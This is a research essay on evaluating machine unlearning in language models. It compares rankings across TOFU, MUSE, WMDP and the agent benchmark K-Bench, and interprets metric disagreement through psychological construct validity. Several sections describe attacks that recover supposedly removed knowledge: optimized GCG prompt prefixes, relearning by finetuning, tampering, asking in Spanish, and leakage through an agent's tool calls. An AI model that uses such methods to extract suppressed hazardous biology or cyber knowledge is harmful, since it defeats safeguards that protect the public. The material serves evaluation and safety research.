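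Selecting checkpoints consistently doesn't fix a score that rewards over-unlearning. GradDiff ranks first on LLaVA with about 61 points, while the next method has 34. Part of that lead comes from its 0% accuracy on text-only multiple-choice questions about the forgotten concepts, which is lower than a model never trained on those concepts would get by guessing.

### Whether different purposes justify different rankings

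One reply is that we shouldn't expect a single ranking, because people use unlearning for different reasons. A company that receives a deletion request has to worry about membership inference. A developer who wants to remove knowledge of pathogens has little reason to care whether an outsider can tell which biology papers were in the training data. Asif and Amiri (2025), in *OFMU*, go further and argue that forgetting must come before utility, because if a model still has harmful content, its other abilities are irrelevant for safety or compliance.

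In the TOFU results, the leading method depends on how much weight privacy gets. Suppose privacy has weight $w$ in an arithmetic mean and the other two scores share the rest equally. GradDiff leads when $w$ is below about 0.26, and SimNPO leads when it is above. Reasonable people could choose a weight on either side, and a paper that states its purpose can defend its choice.

Putting forgetting first still requires someone to decide how much forgetting is enough. If the minimum is the retain model's memorization score of 0.31, and the methods that meet it are ranked by utility, SimNPO ranks first. If the minimum is 0.6, only AltPO and GradDiff qualify, and AltPO ranks first. The competition instead set a minimum for utility and ranked the methods by the average.

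But purpose can't justify every difference between the rankings. TOFU's invented biographies make it a privacy test, and dropping the privacy score doesn't turn it into a test of hazardous knowledge. Recovery under attack would matter for such a test, and neither of the two TOFU rankings includes it. No purpose explains why the winner should depend on a shared learning rate or on which weak baselines are in the table.

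The selection rules of the two TOFU studies suit different practical questions. Dorna and colleagues left privacy out of selection because a developer normally has no retain model to tune against. Their ranking estimates how methods perform when the developer can't see the privacy score, which is the usual situation after a real deletion request. Lee, Kim and Jo estimate each method's best performance when the developer can see that score. AltPO could be the best method when the score is available for selection but a poor one otherwise.

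SimNPO's checkpoint beats those of UNDIAL and IdkNLL on all three of the scores from Dorna and colleagues, so it ranks above them under any weighting. Six of the 28 pairs of methods have the same strict order in both of Dorna and colleagues' rankings and in the ranking from Lee, Kim and Jo without UDS. Five of these pairs involve UNDIAL or IdkNLL, and the sixth puts AltPO above IdkDPO. All three rankings therefore place UNDIAL and IdkNLL below SimNPO and RMU, but they disagree on whether SimNPO, RMU, AltPO, NPO or GradDiff is best.

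## Whether rankings hold across benchmarks, question formats and base models

All three rankings come from one benchmark, TOFU, and one small base model, Llama-3.2-1B. A developer choosing a method will probably have a larger model, different data, and users who phrase questions differently. A ranking helps that developer only if it still holds under those conditions.

### Changing the benchmark

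The most direct test would be to run the same methods on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, tune each method separately on each benchmark, and correlate the rankings. Results from the papers that introduced the methods don't allow this comparison because the papers used different benchmarks. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the benchmarks used to test 12 methods when they were introduced, and only the SimNPO paper used all three of TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found several that relied on WMDP alone.

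In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) finetuned Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3.5-9B on the invented personal records of 5,000 people. They then used five methods to unlearn the records of 1,000 of them: gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO, NPO with a penalty for changing predictions on the retain set (NPO+KL), and IdkDPO. They scored each unlearned model with metrics from several benchmarks, including TOFU's recall of the correct answer, MUSE's KnowMem and a four-choice test in the style of WMDP.

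The next table gives Kendall's tau between the resulting rankings of the five methods, calculated from the published scores. Lower scores are better, and a tied pair counts as neither agreement nor reversal.

| Metrics compared | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU recall and MUSE KnowMem | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| TOFU recall and WMDP-style accuracy | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| MUSE KnowMem and WMDP-style accuracy | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

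Much of this apparent agreement comes from damaged models. Seven of the ten pairs of methods include gradient ascent or GradDiff. On Llama, these two reduced TOFU's model utility from 0.90 to 0.003 and 0.13, respectively, and all three forgetting metrics rank them above the methods that left the model usable. Only the order of the other three methods differs between metrics on Llama. For example, IdkDPO ranks ahead of NPO+KL on TOFU recall but behind it on KnowMem.

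With only five methods, even a tau of 0.8 could be due to chance. The comparison also applied every metric to the same checkpoints and the same invented records, so the table can't show whether a method that removes personal records well would also remove hazardous biology well.

Some evidence suggests that the type of forget set matters. Fan and colleagues found that unlearning on WMDP generally survived quantization better than unlearning on MUSE. A method that looks robust to quantization on one benchmark may therefore look fragile on the other.

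### Multiple choice and open answers

Fan and colleagues applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting models with both multiple-choice questions, the usual format of WMDP and MMLU, and open-ended questions. To measure forgetting, they asked the same WMDP biology questions with and without the answer options. They scored the open answers by entailment, which measures whether the unlearned model's answer is factually consistent with the original model's.

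They sorted the methods into three families: those that push the model's outputs away from the original ones, those that disrupt its internal activations, and those that train it to refuse. The table shows how the families generally ranked. NPO+SAM and NPO+IRM are versions of NPO built to resist later finetuning, and IDK+AP trains the model to refuse forget-set questions and answer other questions normally.

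| Family | Methods | Forgetting, multiple choice | Forgetting, open answers | Forgetting and utility, both formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output-based | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM | 1st | 1st | 3rd |
| Activation-based | RMU, RR, RMU+LAT, TAR | 2nd | no clear order | 1st |
| Refusal-based | ELM, DPO, IDK+AP | 3rd | no clear order | 2nd |

On multiple-choice questions, the refusal-based methods produce clearly less forgetting than the others. On open-answer questions, their results vary much more, and DPO does best among them. The format probably matters because a model trained to say "I don't know" can't give that answer when it must pick a letter. NPO and RMU can also have the same multiple-choice accuracy but quite different open-answer scores.

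Question format makes a larger difference to utility. NPO and RMU score about the same on multiple-choice tests of general ability, but NPO does much worse than RMU on two open-ended tests, IFEval (following instructions) and GSM8K (written maths problems). DPO has no clear advantage over the output-based methods on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, but it stays close to the original model on IFEval and GSM8K.

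The two sets of utility tests differ in the abilities they cover as well as in format, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of format. NPO might damage mathematical reasoning more than factual recall, whatever the format. The forgetting comparison avoids this problem by keeping the questions the same.

Open answers don't solve the problem of collapse, however. In one example from Fan and colleagues, the models unlearned with NPO and RMU both chose a wrong option and wrote nonsense when asked to generate an answer. Nonsense doesn't agree with the original model's answer, so it gets a low entailment score, which counts as successful forgetting. This may partly explain why the output-based family ranks first on open answers.

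Chance accuracy may also be the wrong target for unlearning on multiple-choice tests. In the WMDP-style test from Yu, Jiang and colleagues, models that had not been trained on any of the records scored 24% to 26%, as expected from guessing. Retain models, which had been trained on the other 4,000 people's records, scored 11% to 14%, probably because some wrong options were true of people in those records, which made the models more likely to choose them. If so, a method that scores 25% on such a test is still some way from the retain model.

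The wording around a question can also give a method an unfair advantage. ECO trains a classifier to recognize forget-set questions, then adds noise to the model's representation of them. The standard evaluation code introduces each question with a phrase naming its subject. Thaker and colleagues found that ECO's classifier for WMDP relied on the word "college", which appears in MMLU subject names but not WMDP ones. Without the introductory phrase, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing. This finding applies to the first version of ECO's paper, but any method that inspects the prompt could benefit from such clues.

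### Small changes to the questions

Thaker and colleagues also changed the content of benchmark questions in ways that should make no difference. They replaced one wrong option in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in WMDP's forget texts. They left the correct option in place and dropped questions where the new option might have been right.

On the standard questions, RMU and RMU+LAT appeared to keep nearly all of the original Zephyr-7B's ability. After the change, the original model generally did better, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. RMU's model lost nearly 30% on college biology and 28% over all MMLU subjects, which left it close to guessing, and RMU+LAT did worse than guessing in every category shown. A single term from the forget texts was apparently enough to disrupt how the unlearned models handled the whole question.

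Thaker and colleagues modified TOFU by putting two questions into one prompt, the first about an author to forget and the second about an author to keep. A retain model gives a made-up answer to the first and a correct answer to the second. They compared gradient ascent, ECO and a preference-optimization method that trains the model to refuse, using ROUGE-L on the second answer.

ECO and preference optimization did better than gradient ascent when the retain question was asked alone. In the paired prompts, both lost much of their score, usually because they refused the whole prompt, while gradient ascent's score barely changed. The paired test therefore favours a method that looks worst on the ordinary retain questions. But it measures only what the models kept, so a model that had forgotten nothing would pass easily, and one epoch of gradient ascent may not have removed much.

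Both changes mix forget-set and retain-set content. Simple rewording seems to matter less. Yu, Jiang and colleagues asked for the same invented records in a second phrasing, and on Mistral the amount revealed changed by at most 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. The four unlearning methods they tested there kept the same order. (On Llama and Qwen, the phrasing also changed how often the model finished its task, so those results are hard to interpret.)

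The separation between forget and retain questions also lets very simple filters win. TOFU's question-answer pairs name the author, so Thaker and colleagues could replace any exchange that contained a forget-set name with a refusal. The filter blocked at least 99.7% of forget-set questions and none of the retain questions. For WMDP, they trained a classifier on half of the benchmark's own questions and tested it on the other half:

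| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% |
| Classifier | 31.7% | 39.8% | 54.1% |

The classifier nearly matches RMU on biology without removing anything from the model. Such a filter could still be a sensible safeguard for a hosted model.

### Related text in place of the forget set

*The Erasure Illusion* tests whether a metric gives similar scores to the forget set and to other text that carries the same knowledge. Its procedure generates the second kind of text automatically:

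1. Finetune the original model on the forget set again.
2. Generate continuations of forget-set sentences and rephrase them repeatedly, each time pushing the model's internal representation of the text away from that of the forget set.
3. Keep the sentences that are fluent, that remain far from the forget set in this sense, and that became more probable after the extra finetuning.

The third step is meant to ensure that the knowledge in each sentence can be learned from the forget set. About 100 sentences are enough for a test.

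The experiments apply two methods (NPO and RMU) to three models and three forget sets, producing 18 unlearned models. Scoring each on seven metrics gives 126 comparisons. A comparison counts as inconsistent if the average scores on the two kinds of text differ by more than half a standard deviation. The table gives counts of the published results by forget set.

| Forget set | Inconsistent comparisons | Of these, related text looked less forgotten |
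|---|---|---|
| A fantasy novel | 38 of 42 | 38 |
| Toxic comments | 17 of 42 | 15 |
| WMDP biology texts | 22 of 42 | 15 |

The total is 77 of 126, or 61%, and no metric was consistent in every setting. Part of the explanation is probably that the models had forgotten the exact sentences but kept the knowledge. The two kinds of text also differ in other ways.

Average likelihood was higher on the related text for all 18 unlearned models. This may partly be because a model wrote the related sentences, and language models tend to assign high probability to their own writing. But the zlib metric, which divides by the text's compressed length, was lower on the related text for 12 of the 18. If retained knowledge were the only cause, the two metrics should agree more often. Scoring both kinds of text with a retain model would show how much of the gap is unrelated to unlearning.

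The paper's motivating example has a similar weakness. After a model had unlearned a novel, Min-K% Prob tended to rate fan fiction as less forgotten the more its text differed from the novel's. But the researchers had also finetuned the model on the fan fiction and had not applied unlearning to it. A membership inference metric should detect text that was in the training data. The example shows, as the paper acknowledges, that removing a book's text is a different goal from removing everything related to the book.

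The study compares scores, not rankings, and a shift that affected every method equally would leave a ranking unchanged, but some shifts were very unequal. On WMDP with Llama-3, a metric based on trying to undo the change made by unlearning scored the related text as 0.65 standard deviations less forgotten than the forget set after NPO, but 4.10 more forgotten after RMU. Gaps like these could reverse the order of the two methods.

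Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, give a more direct example of knowledge surviving outside the test questions. After NPO, a model produced meaningless output for a WMDP biology question in English but revealed the same knowledge when asked in Spanish. GradDiff failed in the opposite way, by also removing knowledge that the model should have kept. These are individual cases, but accuracy on the forget questions alone would not show either failure.

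### Testing the model as an agent

K-Bench tests unlearning in language models used as agents, which work in several steps and can call tools. Its agent can search, look up a record and verify a detail. The benchmark checks six outputs for the secret: the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls, those calls together with their results, retrieved passages, the final answer, and a summary requested afterwards.

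For each question, let the leak be the largest share of the secret's tokens found in any of these outputs. If $L_f$ is the average leak on forget-set questions, the overall score is

$$\text{K-Score} = (1 - L_f)\,(1 - |\Delta_r|)\,(1 - \Delta_d)$$

where $\Delta_r$ is the change in the average leak on retain-set questions and $\Delta_d$ is the increase in the share of runs that the agent fails to complete properly. Both changes are relative to the original model, and $\Delta_d$ is zero if failures become rarer. A high score thus requires the agent to withhold forgotten records, reveal the others as before and keep working.

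Checking only the final answer misses many leaks. When the secrets were in the original Mistral's weights, the final answer contained the requested secret for 19% of questions, and either the final answer or the summary contained it for 42%. For Llama, the figures were 15% and 68%, though its agent failed to finish properly in 45% of runs, which left many runs without a final answer. Across the three base models, checking all six outputs instead of only the final answer changed the verdict for 10 of the 30 combinations of method and model with secrets in the weights.

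The secrets can also be in the prompt or in a database that the agent searches. In these cases, TOFU and MUSE measure almost no leakage, while Llama's agent reveals the secret on 22% to 86% of questions. StaR, which filters the agent's reasoning, reduced the share of final answers containing the secret from 83% to 46% when the secret was in a database, but the secret still appeared in the tool results as often as before.

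These results matter to an operator who wants to know whether a whole system is free of someone's data. They are weaker evidence against TOFU and MUSE, which test the weights and give correct results, since the secrets are not there. Unlearning applied to the weights cannot delete a database record, but the operator could delete the record directly.

Reading more outputs also seems to matter less for ranking methods than for detecting leaks. For the five methods in the first table, the leak over all six outputs ($L_f$) has a Kendall's tau with TOFU recall of 0.8 on Llama, 0.8 on Mistral and 1.0 on Qwen. The full K-Score's tau with TOFU recall is −0.6, −0.6 and −0.4 on the same models. The negative correlations therefore come from the K-Score's two terms for utility and failed runs, which put gradient ascent and GradDiff last on all three models.

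The K-Score also has problems as a standard. On Mistral, ECO scores 0.911, higher than the retain model's 0.871, even though ECO leaves the secrets in the weights and the retain model was never trained on them. This version of ECO also had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers identified the forget-set questions for it. The retain model loses points partly because the formula penalizes any difference from the original model in how it handles retain-set questions, even an improvement.

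### Changing the base model

Yu, Jiang and colleagues ran 20 published methods on all three base models, with the secrets stored in the models' weights. None was shown to remove the secrets. The method with the highest K-Score was FLAT on Llama (0.763), RMU on Mistral (0.726) and LoKU on Qwen (0.743). FLAT trains the model to refuse, and LoKU applies a bounded version of gradient ascent to a small set of added weights.

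FLAT was the top method on Llama, but its agent collapsed on Mistral and Qwen. The benchmark records collapse, and gives no K-Score, when at least half of the runs fail on either the forget or the retain questions. Sixteen methods collapsed on Llama, 11 on Mistral and 5 on Qwen. The Llama count is partly an artefact, because the original model already failed on about half of its runs and two of the 16 methods made this only slightly worse.

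Eight methods have a K-Score on both Mistral and Qwen:

| Method | Mistral score | Qwen score | Mistral rank | Qwen rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.726 | 0.530 | 1 | 3 |
| WGA | 0.722 | 0.513 | 2 | 5 |
| UNDIAL (corrected) | 0.619 | 0.493 | 3 | 6 |
| SKU | 0.385 | 0.519 | 4 | 4 |
| LAW | 0.341 | 0.558 | 5 | 2 |
| ELM | 0.266 | 0.708 | 6 | 1 |
| MemFlex | 0.250 | 0.237 | 7 | 7 |
| LLMU | 0.203 | 0.223 | 8 | 8 |

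The squared differences in rank add up to 56, which gives a Spearman's rho of 0.33. This is below the 0.74 needed for statistical significance with eight methods, and much of the agreement comes from the two methods at the bottom. Five of the eight also score below the original Mistral, which scores 0.486 without unlearning.

Each method ran with one group of settings and a similar amount of training, so some of these changes may come from tuning.

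Some differences between studies may also come from the code. UNDIAL is labelled "corrected" here because Yu, Jiang and colleagues found that the OpenUnlearning library handles prompt and padding tokens incorrectly, so its version computes a different loss from the published one. On a test batch, the two losses differed by more than 100%. Dorna and colleagues used that library for their TOFU ranking, so UNDIAL's third place may not reflect the published method. Yu, Jiang and colleagues also ran the library's documented SimNPO recipe on TOFU and matched the published utility but not the published forgetting result. They could not tell why, because the library does not record the settings behind the published figures.

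### How rankings can correlate when the winner changes

A separate experiment gives a more reassuring picture. Yu, Jiang and colleagues ran six methods on the three base models with three random seeds each, for 54 runs, and asked how much of the variance in K-Score each factor explains:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Method | 64% |
| Method-by-model interaction | 24% |
| Base model | 9% |

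The first row measures how much the methods' average scores differ. The interaction measures how much a method's score on a particular model differs from the score expected from the method's average and the model's average. The remaining 3% or so is variation between seeds.

The rankings of the six methods correlate at between 0.77 and 0.94 for each pair of base models. Yet each model had a different winner: UNDIAL (corrected) on Llama, RMU on Mistral and WGA on Qwen. A made-up set of rankings shows how three models can combine correlations this high with three different winners:

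| Method | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| F | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With six methods, Spearman's formula simplifies to $\rho = 1 - \sum d_i^2/35$. Models 1 and 2 differ only in the order of A and B, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and rho is 0.94. The sum is 8 for models 1 and 3, which gives 0.77, and 6 for models 2 and 3, which gives 0.83. The range is the same as in the experiment, and a different method ranks first on each model.

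When two rankings of six methods have different winners, their correlation can be at most 0.94, because the squared rank differences between any two different rankings without ties sum to at least 2. The two base models that correlate at 0.94 must therefore rank the methods identically, except that the top two swap places.

The 64% has a similar explanation. Methods that collapse on every model score low everywhere, while methods that work score higher, and this gap produces a lot of variance. It also produces high correlations, because the failures always rank below the rest. Developers need to know the order of the methods that work, and they can learn little about it from the 64% or the correlations. Yu, Jiang and colleagues likewise conclude that the separation between selective and collapsed methods carries over between models, but not the order among the selective ones.

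Some changes of winner may reflect near-ties. On Mistral, RMU and WGA were only 0.004 apart in the 20-method comparison, which used one seed. On Qwen, RMU scored higher than WGA in that comparison, but WGA came first in the experiment with three seeds. A developer could reasonably treat the two methods as equally good on both models. Near-ties don't explain FLAT's collapse on Mistral and Qwen, where all or nearly all of its runs failed.

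Yu, Jiang and colleagues also ranked the 20 methods more strictly. A method qualified only if it kept at least 80% of the original model's correct answers on the retain set, raised the rate of failed runs by no more than 20 percentage points and avoided collapse. One method qualified on Llama, six on Mistral and ten on Qwen. Only ELM qualified on all three, although it did not have the highest K-Score on any of them.

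## What the disagreements say about what is being measured

The order of the leading unlearning methods changes with the metric, the weighting, the question format and the base model. Psychologists have long faced a similar problem. They can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly, and two tests of the same trait may rank people differently. Their theory of measurement helps interpret such disagreements.

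### Construct validity

A construct is an attribute that researchers assume lies behind test scores, and construct validity is the degree to which a score measures it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) developed the idea for attributes that have no fully accepted measure. In one of its examples, a test score correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to predict sweating, but a researcher who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety also has to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. Likewise, a ROUGE score of 0.1 on forget-set questions is a fact about a model's answers, but "the model has forgotten" is a claim about a construct and needs more evidence.

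That evidence comes in several kinds:

- Criterion validity: the score correlates with an independent outcome that people accept as the standard. Where a retain model exists, distance from it can play this part.
- Convergent validity: different ways of measuring the property agree with each other.
- Discriminant validity: the score doesn't correlate too strongly with measures of other properties. A forgetting metric, for example, shouldn't simply track loss of general ability.

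*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) argues that researchers need both convergent and discriminant evidence, and should therefore measure at least two traits by at least two methods. Its classic example of failure is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three of the test's subtests correlated with each other at only 0.23 to 0.31, but with subtests of mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48, so the test gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate trait.

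The studies that test unlearning metrics use two procedures that Cronbach and Meehl describe. The first compares groups that should differ. For example, researchers tested a scale of attitudes to the church on churchgoers and non-churchgoers. Dorna and colleagues and Chen and colleagues compare models that were trained on the target facts with models that weren't. The second procedure changes the thing being measured and checks how its score responds. Quantization and relearning serve this purpose by changing the model.

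Few AI benchmarks get even this much scrutiny. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately (average kappa 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Psychologists don't always follow their field's advice on validity either. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers quantify construct validity and that the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

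### The argument from disagreement

It is tempting to conclude from the conflicting rankings that unlearning metrics don't work. Written out, the argument is roughly this:

1. If the metrics all measured one property well, they would put the same checkpoints in nearly the same order.
2. They put the same checkpoints in different orders.
3. Therefore, some of the metrics are poor measures, or "unlearning" is a name for several properties.

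#### Would good metrics agree?

Two metrics that measure the same attribute should usually agree. Cronbach and Meehl allow one exception, when a second attribute raises one score and lowers the other. Refusal is plausibly such an attribute. A model that answers "I don't know" gets a low ROUGE score, which looks like forgetting, but it scores poorly on FADE because retain models rarely refuse.

The converse of the premise is false, and it's an easy mistake to make. Metrics that agree may still all be bad. Suppose two metrics produce the scores

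$$m_1 = k_1 + c, \qquad m_2 = k_2 + c$$

where $c$ is the model's general ability and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are unrelated to each other and to $c$. If $k_1$ and $k_2$ have the same variance, the correlation between the metrics is

$$r_{12} = \frac{\text{Var}(c)}{\text{Var}(c) + \text{Var}(k)}$$

If some of the models have collapsed, $c$ varies a lot. With three times the variance of $k$, it produces a correlation of 0.75 between two metrics that have nothing else in common. A researcher can check for this by measuring general ability separately, as $u$, and computing the partial correlation:

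$$r_{12 \cdot u} = \frac{r_{12} - r_{1u}\,r_{2u}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{1u}^2)(1 - r_{2u}^2)}}$$

Here each metric correlates with $c$ at $\sqrt{0.75} = 0.87$, so the partial correlation is 0. Dropping collapsed models, as Khan and colleagues did, is a rougher way to control for $c$.

The TOFU comparison by Dorna and colleagues passes a simple version of the discriminant test. Across its eight methods, the memorization and utility scores have a rank correlation of 0.11, so the memorization score wasn't just measuring lost utility. But Dorna and colleagues had already selected checkpoints that scored well on both. The same check on all their checkpoints would be more informative.

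Agreement between two metrics is also weaker evidence when they work in similar ways. Campbell and Fiske call agreement between very similar methods reliability, and reserve validity for agreement between very different ones. Extraction strength and exact memorization both compare the model's predicted tokens with a single reference text, so agreement between them is closer to a repeated measurement than to independent confirmation.

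#### Do the metrics really disagree?

Many of the correlations come from eight methods or fewer and don't differ significantly from zero. This matters less here because the premise requires only that near-perfect agreement be ruled out. In the attack study by Che and colleagues, rankings on direct questions correlated at −0.59 with rankings after tampering, over eight methods. The approximate 95% interval runs from −0.9 to 0.2, which is compatible with no relation but not with strong agreement.

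Noise in the questions doesn't explain this either. Random error shrinks a correlation according to

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

where $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities, the shares of each score's variance that are not error. The eight methods' accuracies on direct questions have a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points. If the test used all of the nearly 1,300 WMDP biology questions, sampling error accounts for about 1.2 points, which gives a reliability of about 0.8. The scores after tampering are much more spread out, so their reliability is close to 1. Two perfectly related rankings would then still correlate at about 0.9.

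Metrics generally agree on which methods ruin a model, if they measure utility. They disagree on how to rank the methods that leave it usable.

#### Poor measures, several properties, or a faulty experiment

The conclusion leaves out the possibility that some disagreements come from badly designed experiments, and such disagreements aren't evidence about unlearning. Cronbach and Meehl list bad design as one of three explanations for a result that contradicts a prediction. The others are that the test doesn't measure the construct and that the theory about the construct is wrong. Khan and colleagues found clear examples of bad design, including duplicate questions in the forget and retain sets and a scoring rule that hid what the model had learned.

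Some metrics also measure knowledge poorly. ROUGE drops when a model gives the right answer in different words, and Dorna and colleagues found that paraphrased probability often fails to distinguish models that know the facts from models that don't.

Better metrics wouldn't remove all of the disagreement, because people use "unlearning" for different things. Ren and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as methods meant to remove knowledge, and RMU and refusal training as methods meant to suppress it in the output. A benchmark that ranks all of these together is comparing methods with different aims.

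Even a single definition can contain a conflict. Ren and colleagues define the task as bringing the model's outputs as close as possible to the retain model's. They say this implies that the model should give as little information as possible about the forget set. That doesn't follow, because a retain model can often predict part of the answer, and a model that matches it will reveal that part too.

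*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example of removal without suppression. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, so its training data contains no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse because the data includes people's own photographs of the character. Suppression can also happen without removal. In a 2019 ruling on the right to be forgotten, the EU's Court of Justice required Google to keep certain results from users searching within the EU, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data.

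The next table shows how three kinds of model would do on three properties, assuming that every measurement is perfect.

| Model | Withholds the information | Free of the data's influence | Past use of the data is undetectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with a perfect output filter | Yes | No | Only if its refusals don't stand out |
| Retain model that can infer the fact from other data | No | Yes | Yes |
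| Over-unlearned model | Yes | No | No |

A perfect suppression metric would rank the retain model last, while a perfect removal metric would rank it first. Averaging the two scores to cancel out error would be a mistake, because neither score contains any error.

Splitting one construct into several is also an easy way to explain away bad results, so Cronbach and Meehl require fresh data to test the revised theory. If removal, suppression and privacy are separate properties, metrics within each group should agree better than metrics from different groups, even after controlling for utility. The checkpoints that Dorna and colleagues released would allow that test. The closest existing evidence is from Che and colleagues, who found that prompt attacks correlate more closely with each other than with tampering attacks. This suggests that resistance to prompting and to tampering are at least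 partly different properties.

Whether something counts as a property or as interference depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Campbell and Fiske note that a habit of agreeing with every statement on a questionnaire is a nuisance to one researcher and the object of study for another. In unlearning, refusal interferes with measuring knowledge, but it may be the result that the operator of a hosted model wants. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent extension of Campbell and Fiske's framework in psychology, lists ambiguous distinctions between trait (the property) and method (the interference) as one limitation of existing statistical versions, and proposes a way to resolve it.

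### When the test supplies the answer

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), three of whom also helped create TOFU, question the attacks researchers use to show that unlearning has failed. They argue that an attack meant to reveal leftover knowledge may instead teach the model that knowledge, and that the attack's result depends on the form of the question.

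To test relearning, Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors, ten for each. They finetuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others. Accuracy on the held-out questions rose substantially, although Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU and could not have been pretrained on it. They conclude that TOFU contains patterns that carry over from the retain set to the forget set.

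Accuracy may also have risen because the model learned how to answer multiple-choice questions, or how to spot wrong options written by a machine. Each author has ten questions, so a random split would put the same authors on both sides, and the paper's main text doesn't say that the split kept them apart. A rise in accuracy after relearning therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge was there before. Dorna and colleagues allow for this by giving the retain model the same training and comparing the gains. WMDP has no retain model, so evaluators can't make that correction.

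Prompts can add information too. Enhanced GCG is an attack that searches for a string of up to 100 tokens to place before every question. In earlier work by Łucki and colleagues, a string optimized on fewer than ten examples raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP biology to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues calculate that encoding the answers at this accuracy takes

$$1300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1430 \text{ bits}$$

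and that 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold

$$100 \times \log_2 32000 \approx 1500 \text{ bits}$$

The string might contain the answers. The number of bits required is much lower, since guessing alone gets a quarter of the questions right. By the standard formula from information theory, about 380 bits would be enough. But this shows only that the answers would fit. The search used fewer than ten examples, and it's hard to see how it could have encoded the answers to more than a thousand questions it never used.

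Their experiment is more persuasive but has the same difficulty. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biology test until it had memorized the answers, then optimized a string on that copy using seven questions. Adding the string to the ordinary model's prompts raised its accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried knowledge over from the copy, as Feng and colleagues suggest, or helped the ordinary model use what it already knew. Either way, accuracy rose by 14 points in a model that had not undergone unlearning, compared with 11 points for the strongest prompt attack on SimNPO in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*. An evaluator should therefore run the same string on the original model, and on a model without the knowledge if there is one.

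The form of the question changes the results as much as the attack does. With Enhanced GCG, accuracy on WMDP biology was 53.9% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, and 26.3% when the model had to write the answer. Finetuning also brought unlearned models back to roughly their original accuracy when the researchers compared letters, but not when they compared the probabilities of the answers' full text, particularly for NPO. Cronbach and Meehl describe the same problem in schools, where a test is a poor measure of ability if coaching improves pupils' test scores but not their schoolwork.

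Feng and colleagues also compared the original Zephyr-7B with versions unlearned by RMU and NPO. For each question, they looked for the shortest added text that made the model answer correctly, and counted a success if that text was short enough.

| What the model had to do | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the correct letter above the other three | Slightly fewer successes than the original | Slightly fewer successes than the original |
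| Rank the correct letter above every other token | Far fewer | Far fewer |
| Write the correct answer | Fewer (biology and cybersecurity) | More |

The first two rows differ because the model still gives the right letter a higher probability than the wrong ones, but gives some other output a higher probability than any letter. It has mostly lost the tendency to answer with a letter. In the last row, NPO does worse than no unlearning. These results cover two methods and the first 100 questions on each subject. Feng and colleagues offer them as proof that the problem exists, not as an estimate of how common it is.

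### From invented authors to hazardous knowledge

Most of the evidence about metrics comes from TOFU's invented authors, and it probably carries over well to deletion requests, which also concern identifiable records. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning because it involves identifiable records. They call simple metrics useful for tracking progress but unsuitable when safety depends on the result.

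Hazardous knowledge differs in at least three ways. One is that there is no retain model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that evaluations of large models therefore rely on proxies, and Kim and colleagues describe evaluation without a retrained reference as an open challenge even for image classifiers. Without a reference, nobody can say how much a model should know after successful unlearning. A model that has read no dangerous material might still score above 25% on WMDP by using ordinary biology to eliminate options.

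Hazardous facts are also entangled with ordinary science. TOFU's fictional author profiles are unrelated to each other, so a method can delete one and leave the rest alone. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from a capability, which combines many facts and skills. A model that has lost its knowledge of security exploits might reconstruct them from basic programming knowledge. Removing knowledge of exploits can also do harm, because a model that can't recognize a vulnerability may write code that contains it.

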